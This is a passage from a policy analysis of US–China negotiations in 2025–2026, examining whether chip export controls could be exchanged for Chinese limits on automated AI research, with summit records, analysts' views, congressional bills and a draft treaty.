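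In both cases, the concessions each government made were mostly removals of its own recent restrictions. In March 2025, China still exported those rare earths without special licences, and the United States still allowed sales of the H20 and the software. By August, each side had regained some of what it had lost since March but had gained nothing new. This is closer to what Tollison and Willett called leverage than to a mutually beneficial trade. A limit on automated AI research would be a new obligation for whichever country accepted it, and the two governments have not yet traded chips for a new obligation.

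#### A share of the sales

Washington also charged for the H20 licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

Beijing was not a party to this arrangement and conceded nothing. By then it was also discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips. On 31 July its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20. Lutnick had publicly called it America's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found his comments insulting. Nvidia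 sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials asked the United States in the summer of 2025 to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the main constraint on Huawei, as part of a trade deal. The United States is not known to have offered to do so.

### The autumn truce

The trade war resumed that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, covering some products made abroad with Chinese materials. It also planned to review case by case any exports meant for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

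Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. The United States would cut one set of tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend its ownership rule for a year. The list includes no limits on AI by either country.

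This is the best-documented exchange of one export control for another, because both suspensions appear in the same text. But the American rule covered blacklisted companies of every kind, and the truce did not change the performance limit on chips. A few days later, Trump told CBS News that the United States would not let China have Nvidia's most advanced chips (investingLive, 2025).

The two sides soon disagreed about what China had promised. The White House had described the general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Six months later, according to Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win*, China was still tightly restricting some of the rare earths it had put under licence in April 2025, and the controls had disrupted American aerospace and chip factories. After the leaders met again in May 2026, the White House said only that China would "address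 U.S. concerns" about shortages. Beijing's statements did not mention this pledge (S&P Global, 2026).

The United States and China argued for most of a year over chip shipments, which both could count at the border. That is a bad sign for a limit on automated research, which would be harder to measure.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Trump said that Xi had responded positively, but he announced no Chinese concession.

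The Commerce Department issued the detailed rule in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States had to confirm what the chips could do before they went to China, and Nvidia could not send China more than half as many as it sold to American customers. The testing also let the US government collect its share without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids. A Taiwanese company makes the chips, so they had to be imported for testing, and the day after the rule came out Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such imports.

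Before December 2025, a president who wanted Chinese limits on AI could have offered to allow H200 sales in return. Trump instead allowed them in exchange for money, which comes from Nvidia or its customers, so Beijing did not have to change any policy. A later president could still threaten to withdraw the licences, but that would be a penalty rather than a new reward, and it would have little effect while China was buying so few of the chips.

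### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the same week his administration cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)). He said the H200 had also come up.

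The US trade representative, however, said chip export controls were not discussed, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Both accounts could be true if the leaders discussed sales of one chip but not the export rules. In either case, nobody has reported that one subject was made conditional on the other.

The official American record doesn't support reports on some news sites that the two leaders signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers minerals, an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, Iran and North Korea, but doesn't mention AI or chips. The Next Web also reported that the signed text people were watching for never appeared.

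The summit created a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods". Advanced chips are among the most sensitive goods the two countries trade, so the governments probably can't use the board to negotiate over them. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, observed that neither side announced new export controls or tariffs at the summit. The truce was holding, but neither government was using it to settle the dispute over chips.

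### Washington, September 2026

AI risk got more attention before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Foreign ministry diplomats had represented China in Geneva, but now Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, could deal with AI as well.

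That would make it easier to link chips with AI limits, because the same people could negotiate both, but they do not seem to have linked them. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) describes the AI discussions as taking place alongside the economic ones and covering a separate area.

Xi came closest to linking export controls with AI risk. In talks at the White House on 24 September, he said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could continue to discuss its risks. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The last phrase was probably a criticism of export controls, and it suggests that Beijing sees them as an obstacle to cooperation on AI. Xi did not say what China would do if the United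 States removed them.

The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said that both sides had agreed to use that name, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is otherwise almost identical to the White House's but says "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

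The incident channel could help with a research trigger, since a country that reached an agreed level of automation would need a way to report it. Neither country currently has to report this. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. The White House said China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels" (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). None of these reports describes a chip concession, so the United States seems to have obtained the dialogue and the channel without easing its controls.

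### The November rule

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department made public a rule on remote computing. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rule's main changes. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. The rule also narrows the ways a chip factory can show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

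The first change targets overseas rentals, so new chips for a cluster like the one Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia would probably now need a licence. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). How much of this compute China loses will depend on how strictly the United States enforces the rule.

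Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the Commerce Department's rule and directed its release. Bessent's Treasury had therefore negotiated the AI dialogue with China in September and tightened the chip controls in November. It could have offered Beijing a delay to the rule in return for concessions on AI, but there is no sign that it tried.

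Politics in Washington may explain the timing better than the negotiations do. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, which strengthened the people who wanted tougher controls.

*What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction". China's commerce ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and warned of countermeasures. The published terms of the 2025 truce don't bar the United States from adding chip controls, so the ministry was presumably relying on something less formal. An agreement to trade chips for research limits would have to state which future controls the United States was giving up.

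### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of that minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). That day, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

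The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement extends the promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima, and it covers how armed forces use AI rather than how companies develop it.

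Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy.

Trump and Xi made no progress on chips in Shenzhen. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that a separate meeting with President Putin of Russia also produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (*Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

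Bessent had also planned for officials to hold a round of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it took place. The officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced their meeting.

On 24 November, five days after the summit, China extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, and China could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting it lapse. It now ends on 10 January, with the rest of the truce. The Straits Times quoted Zhao Minghao of Fudan University as saying that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could still escalate if the next American restriction went further.

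By then Nvidia had brought Huang back as chief executive, after Trump lobbied for it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought this reassured Beijing because it showed that Trump believed in selling technology to China whatever his officials wanted. If Beijing sees Trump this way, it may expect more chip sales without offering anything in return. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the truce expires.

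### What the controls have bought

The United States eased its export controls on four occasions in 2025 and early 2026 in exchange for something.

| Date | What the United States eased | What it received | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Controls on chip design software and, less clearly, the H20 | Rare-earth shipments | China |
| August 2025 | H20 licences | 15 per cent of revenue | Nvidia and AMD |
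| November 2025 | Rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms | Suspended mineral controls, soybean purchases, an end to investigations of chip companies | China |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales | 25 per cent of proceeds | Nvidia or its customers |

No official statement or news report shows either government exchanging a chip control for a limit on AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese text mentions such an exchange, and Lutnick and Bessent, the officials who spoke most openly about trading chips, said the United States had traded them for magnets. A secret understanding is possible, like the one between the United States and Japan over Okinawa, but it would be hard to hide from the laboratories whose research it limited.

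Nobody is known to have tried the exchange and failed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is impossible. Biden's officials refused to discuss the controls, and Trump's administration has so far asked for minerals, purchases and money. The record is clearer about what American governments wanted from China than about what China would have agreed to.

The promises the two governments made about AI required little of them. They agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a dialogue and an incident channel without bargaining over chips. The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks after Lima and again three days before Shenzhen, which did not prevent or undo the AI statements. This fits Sebenius's warning that adding an issue can destroy a modest agreement, because Beijing might have demanded relief on chips if Washington had linked the two subjects. We can infer little from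 this about what Beijing would want in return for accepting a tight trigger, which could stop some of its companies' most valuable work.

Rare earths create another difficulty. Beijing has learned that it can get American controls eased by restricting mineral exports and then lifting the restrictions. This costs China some export revenue and encourages other countries to open mines, but it doesn't constrain Chinese AI companies. As long as this works, Beijing has little reason to offer limits on AI research instead.

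A US government that wanted research limits would therefore have to refuse to trade chips for minerals, which would be hard while American car and aircraft factories were short of magnets. Mines and refineries outside China could eventually reduce this pressure, but they take years to build. By then, China may be making enough high-bandwidth memory to need fewer American chips, and the United States could lose its own leverage.

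### Whether chips are still worth anything to Beijing

China's reluctance to buy the H200 raises a more basic doubt about trading chips for concessions, because Beijing has no reason to give anything up for the chips if it doesn't want them. Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips in September 2026, according to Stan, and Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders".

Bessent's explanation was that China was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. Every order for Nvidia takes a customer from Huawei and its Chinese competitors, which need large orders to improve their chips and software. If this is Beijing's main reason, offering more H200s won't help, and a better Nvidia chip might worry it even more because Chinese companies would find it harder to resist.

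Beijing may also distrust the chips. Its regulator accused Nvidia of building backdoors into the H20, and the H200 must pass through a laboratory in the United States before it reaches China. No public evidence supports the accusation, and it gave Beijing a convenient reason to favour Chinese suppliers. Still, a government might reasonably hesitate to depend on hardware that its main rival has handled.

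The supply of American chips is also unreliable. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, and it restricted remote computing three days before a summit. A Chinese company that designed its systems around the H200 could lose access after an American election or a scandal. Beijing therefore has good reason to discount any promise of future chips, which would weaken a deal that delivered chips in tranches.

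The terms were also poor. Someone has to pay the 25 per cent, and most of each company's H200 allowance reportedly has to stay outside mainland China. Until November, companies could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad without meeting any of these terms, so some would have had little use for the H200 even if Beijing had encouraged them to buy it.

Other evidence suggests that American chips in general are still valuable to China. Buyers pay well above the normal price for smuggled chips, and ByteDance and Tencent took some H200s when they could get them. Chinese negotiators asked for high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Beijing also protested strongly when Washington moved to cut off remote computing in 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if the computing power were worthless to it.

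These facts fit together if Chinese companies want computing power from any source, while the government wants it without becoming dependent on the United States. Refusing the H200 could also be a bargaining tactic, since a buyer that looks uninterested may get a better offer. Beijing seems to have rejected a limited number of older chips, on terms that Washington can change at any time. It might concede more for memory or chipmaking machines, but selling those would do the most to end American leverage.

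The November rule may help tell these explanations apart. If Chinese companies stayed away from the H200 because they could rent something better abroad, they should order more now that renting is harder. If orders stay low even though computing power is scarcer, Beijing's wish for its own chip industry is probably the main reason, and Washington will need to offer something other than finished chips.

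## What governments, legislators and analysts say about the exchange

Most people who publicly debate trading chip export controls have in mind a broader safety agreement than a limit on automated AI research. Only some of their arguments apply to the narrower limit. American and Chinese officials mostly discuss chips and AI risk separately. Congress is close to restricting what a president could offer.

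### Easing the controls for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to supporting a trade. He backed the chip controls in a newspaper essay in January 2023 because he thought they could give the United States a big lead. By May 2026 he thought they had failed, since Chinese models were only about six months behind. He told The Wire China that loosening or removing the controls to get a safety agreement "would be a trade worth considering", though he would not give them up for nothing.

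Mallaby thinks criminals and terrorists are more likely to do serious harm with AI than China is. He wants an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the U.S. and Chinese governments review models before release and neither allows powerful open-weight ones. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with McGuire, he suggested that other countries could then receive AI if they accepted the same rules, much as the nuclear treaty offered them civil reactors.

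His evidence that Beijing might agree comes from about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour of China, in which people raised AI safety unprompted. His translator warned him that the Communist Party mostly wanted to go faster. Since then, Xi has devoted one of the four parts of a major speech to AI safety, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The concern has therefore reached the top of the government, at least in words, but Xi asked for AI that people can control, not for slower research.

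Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School objected to Mallaby's comparison because a reactor looks very different from a bomb, while the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work. A research trigger would pose a similar problem for negotiators, who would have to distinguish automated research from ordinary programming.

Mallaby's pact would also regulate the release of models, but a country could pass every pre-release review and still automate its AI research using only unreleased models. Mallaby doubts that self-improving AI will decide the contest, because organisations take a long time to adopt new systems. If he is right, selling chips is less dangerous, but there is also less reason to accept a research limit in exchange.

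### Pressure before limits

McGuire thinks China will accept real limits only when it has lost hope of catching up and fears American retaliation if it cheats. He considers three ways to win China's agreement. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that Beijing keeps its word, or it could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He prefers the third option, in which Washington tightens the controls until China is so far behind that it would value even modest limits on American AI.

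This depends on his reading of Chinese attitudes. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If so, Beijing would be suspicious of any limit on its research, whatever Washington offered in return. It would probably be even more suspicious of a limit imposed under maximum pressure, since these strategists warn against that kind of arms control.

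The Cold War gives McGuire only partial support. He points out that the two superpowers agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union responded to being behind by building more missiles, and it accepted a limit on launchers only in 1972, when it had more than the United States. Japan's acceptance of a smaller fleet in 1922 fits McGuire's theory better, because its government thought it could not afford to continue the naval arms race. China would have to reach a similar conclusion about AI, and McGuire says it currently expects to catch up.

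Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published during the Beijing summit, also recommends tighter controls. It argues that stopping smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. Anthropic expects that if the two countries were level, companies would release models with less testing and governments would avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind.

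Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. Its argument about racing may still be right, but a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing each other.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks could continue under tighter controls. Domino Theory quotes him saying that presenting Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments could use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. China would have fewer American chips for such a system to run on.

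Ding also doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race in which adding competitors raises the danger under some conditions and lowers it under others. The model is about the number of competitors rather than the size of a lead, so it supports his view only indirectly.

The Shenzhen summit was a rough test of Triolo's claim. Washington announced its rule on remote computing just before it, and the two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. But neither government has announced that the planned technical talks took place. This is consistent with Triolo's warning, though it may have another cause.

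### Why would a state far ahead limit itself?

One difficulty with McGuire's plan is that China would want limits most when it was far behind, which is when the United States would seem to need them least. With an 18-month lead, American companies could stop for a year and still be about six months ahead if China continued at the same pace. The United States could then slow down without an agreement or concessions to China.

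The United States might still want an agreement if it feared its own systems. If researchers needed three years to learn how to control an automated laboratory, a one-year pause would be too short, and by then China would have reached the same dangerous point. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal from Anthropic for a pause that would apply only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. China would have to take part. Anthropic therefore supports both a large lead and, under some conditions, a joint halt, but China might be less willing to join after years of tighter export controls.

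Staff at American AI companies could also push Washington towards limits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies, some of them senior, signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. They work where AI research is being automated, so their concern is better informed than most, but Washington can ignore it more easily than it could ignore a Congress that refused to pay for battleships.

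In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue for seeking a deal without waiting for a bigger lead. They think export controls have slowed China but can only delay its development of very powerful AI, so the United States will eventually need an agreement anyway. They recommend reassuring Beijing that Washington does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. That reassurance might be worth a lot to Chinese leaders and would not add to their computing power. But it would be harder to deliver than chips, because Beijing can't verify American intentions the way it can count processors.

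### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants the two governments to discuss extreme risks without either side offering anything in exchange. He argues that this has become possible because China now takes those risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them, and Clark said the results were similar to Anthropic's. The talks would start with how to test models, and each side would withhold sensitive details, such as the specialised biology knowledge it uses.

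MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that US-China safety talks should be an exchange of methods between experts, not a negotiation. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful without waiting for the other. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models. They also don't want Washington to use the talks to hold back Chinese AI, because that would give Beijing reason to distrust the talks.

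They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce it, but each government already wanted humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This approach suits measures that a country would take anyway, such as testing models for help with biological weapons. It suits a limit on automated research much less well, because a country that accepted one could fall behind if its rival carried on. Neither government is likely to adopt a tight trigger just because its experts have heard a good case for it. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the two sides might eventually agree on red lines after building trust, but they don't explain what would persuade either side to accept one that could put it at a disadvantage.

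Separate talks could still produce things that a later bargain would need, such as shared tests and a common vocabulary. They also protect modest agreements from a dispute over chips, which was Sebenius's concern about adding issues. But if the two sides spend two years building trust, China may need imported chips less by the time anyone proposes a trade, and AI research may be much more automated.

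### What the two governments say

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. According to Semafor, he also called America "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI and said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead.

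That explanation is incomplete, because McGuire says Beijing had long sought such a dialogue. It also has little bearing on research limits. Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, which both governments want and neither needs a concession to accept. The planned incident channel is closer to a trigger, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained what would happen after a warning.

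American officials differ over selling chips to China. After the Beijing summit, Trump said of the H200 chip that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed some sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes both remarks and interprets the mixed messages as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and preserving the American lead.

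Trump seems more willing to sell chips than to restrict AI research. He has ruled out strong regulation of AI, which would include a tight trigger that bound American companies. His administration might therefore allow chip exports but refuse the research limits that those exports could have helped to secure.

When Washington announced the November rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused it of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Chinese government thinks the restrictions should never have existed, so it has little reason to make concessions in exchange for relief. It may make them anyway, but its concessions in 2025 consisted mainly of lifting its own restrictions.

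The Fudan analysis, by three research assistants, comes closer to linking the two subjects. It calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. This suggests that Washington should ease its controls to show good faith, perhaps before China has promised anything, whereas in a trade, access to the chips would depend on what China does.

The same authors say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval", such as the terms Washington set for the H200, as a substitute for fair market access. Beijing might also object to a deal that released chips in tranches, because Washington would still decide when to approve each delivery. A neutral body or an agreed test of compliance might reduce that objection. The authors expect step-by-step consultations on specific chip issues, so they don't rule out a gradual exchange.

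AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Chinese experts, none of whom offers to limit research in return for chips. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants both sides to share testing methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept rules that the United States defined alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants red lines that both sides can accept, mainly on using AI to control nuclear weapons.

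In September Xiao urged both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, a smaller request than easing the controls. The United States did the opposite two months later. She also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics.

This silence is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept. A Chinese scholar who proposed giving up research freedom for American chips would contradict the government's goal of technological independence and weaken its negotiating position by suggesting what it might concede.

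### Congress and the American promise

Congress may soon prevent a president from offering some chips in an exchange. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, the measures had not become law.

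MacCarthy (2026) reported in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. The House had separately passed the Remote Access Security Act. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the previous year's defence bill, and MacCarthy does not list it among the current measures.

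| Bill | What it would do | What it would mean for a promise to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | The president could offer H200s but not newer chips, and Congress would have a say |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips | The seller could see where the chips went, but Beijing might trust them less |
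| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment | An offer of equipment would require allies to undo new rules too |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department more authority over chips rented abroad | The president could more easily grant or withdraw access to rented chips |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Deliveries could stop whenever American companies wanted more chips |

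The AI OVERWATCH Act would have the largest effect on a bargain. If it became law in December 2026, its 18-month ban would last until at least June 2028. China is likely to be short of domestically made chips for much of that time, so Washington could not offer its better chips when they were worth most to Beijing. H200s would remain available, but Chinese companies have been buying few of them, and they will be more outdated by 2028.

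A ban could help in one respect, because an offer to lift it would be something new, unlike the H200 sales that Trump has already allowed. And if Congress voted to lift it in return for Chinese limits, the promise would have the support in Washington that the deals with North Korea and Iran lacked. That vote would be difficult to get. Congress could add conditions on other subjects, as it did with emigration in the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and Beijing would have to negotiate without knowing the final terms.

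The Remote Access Security Act might leave the president with the most useful concession. McGuire noted in the debate with Mallaby that the United States could in principle shut off computing power that China rented from American companies at any time, while a chip embargo would take a few years to have full effect. But he thought identifying the Chinese customers would be complicated because they can use front companies.

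Both parties support tighter controls. MacCarthy reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, backed the measures in the defence bill and that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, apparently did too. Their support grew after the scandal in which Jensen Huang briefly lost his job at Nvidia. Congress similarly restricted satellite launches in China in 1998 after allegations about American companies. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that China would face new restrictions after the next scandal even if it kept its promises.

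The president's officials may not agree on an offer either. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over foreign chip sales, including a clash between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. The Treasury runs the AI dialogue but Commerce issues the licences, so a promise from the Treasury would be worth more to Beijing if Commerce supported it.

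### Where the camps disagree about the facts

Mallaby and McGuire disagree about whether a shortage of chips will eventually hold Chinese models back. Mallaby points out that the gap is still small after four years of controls. McGuire replies that the controls hurt more as training requires more computing power. He said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time unless the United States supplied them. McGuire will have been wrong about the most important part of his case if Chinese companies keep pace through 2028 mainly on domestic chips, while Mallaby will have underestimated the effect of the controls if those companies fall well behind.

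They also need to know how much Beijing wants American chips. MacCarthy thinks Chinese leaders would rather accept weaker chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. If so, the controls are a poor bargaining tool as well as a poor barrier. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and denied that imports would slow China's own chip industry. But an executive who wants to buy chips has a reason to say this, and Beijing may overrule him.

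Analysts also disagree about how Beijing would react to falling further behind. McGuire expects it to become more willing to accept limits, while Triolo expects it to become less willing to talk. Nobody has seen how a Chinese government acts when it is 18 months behind in AI and has no prospect of catching up, so both are extrapolating from arms control and from reactions to much milder pressure. Washington would have to impose most of the pressure before it found out who was right, and by then it might have lost the cooperation it wanted.

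The value of the exchange depends on how much automated AI research speeds up further AI research. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power becomes a lead in methods, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and will increasingly have AI do the research. Mallaby and ChinAI put more weight on the slow adoption of AI across an economy or an army. If that effect of automated research is weak, Washington can sell chips at less risk but would gain little from a research trigger. A trigger could be very valuable if the effect is strong, but the chips offered for it would then be much more dangerous to sell.

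## Draft agreements and the terms a workable exchange would need

Two designs contain most of the terms needed to exchange chips for a limit on automated AI research, though no published agreement covers only that exchange. A draft treaty from 2025 would have the United States and China accept the same limits and let them trade chips under supervision. An earlier proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would make chip imports conditional on following safety rules.

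### A joint halt with open chip sales

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction if companies build it too soon. The treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared data centre. The treaty also restricts research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.

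Members could buy AI chips from each other fairly freely, with "a presumption of approval", though a joint technical body would track each sale. They would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get because Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to each sale. Scher and colleagues point out that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join, build up its chip factories and then leave.

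The limit on training makes the chip sales less dangerous. A Chinese company with another 100,000 H200s could serve more customers with its existing models, but it could not lawfully train a much stronger one. The limit would also remove much of the value of the American compute lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". China would also get an equal veto over the agreement's main decisions.

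In return, China would have to hold back its own chip industry. The treaty restricts research into better chips and manufacturing methods, partly because efficient chips are easier to hide. The rule would bind both Nvidia and Huawei, but it would keep Huawei several years behind Nvidia. Beijing seems to have turned down H200s partly to help Huawei grow, so it may like this clause least.

The treaty has no trigger for research automation, because Scher and colleagues wanted to stop progress before AI systems could do the research. They write that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they doubted that existing models could do enough research to matter.

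That assumption is now out of date. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. METR thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A ban on large training runs would still let companies run the models they already have, so an agreement made today would also have to limit how companies use those models.

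### Chips for certified countries

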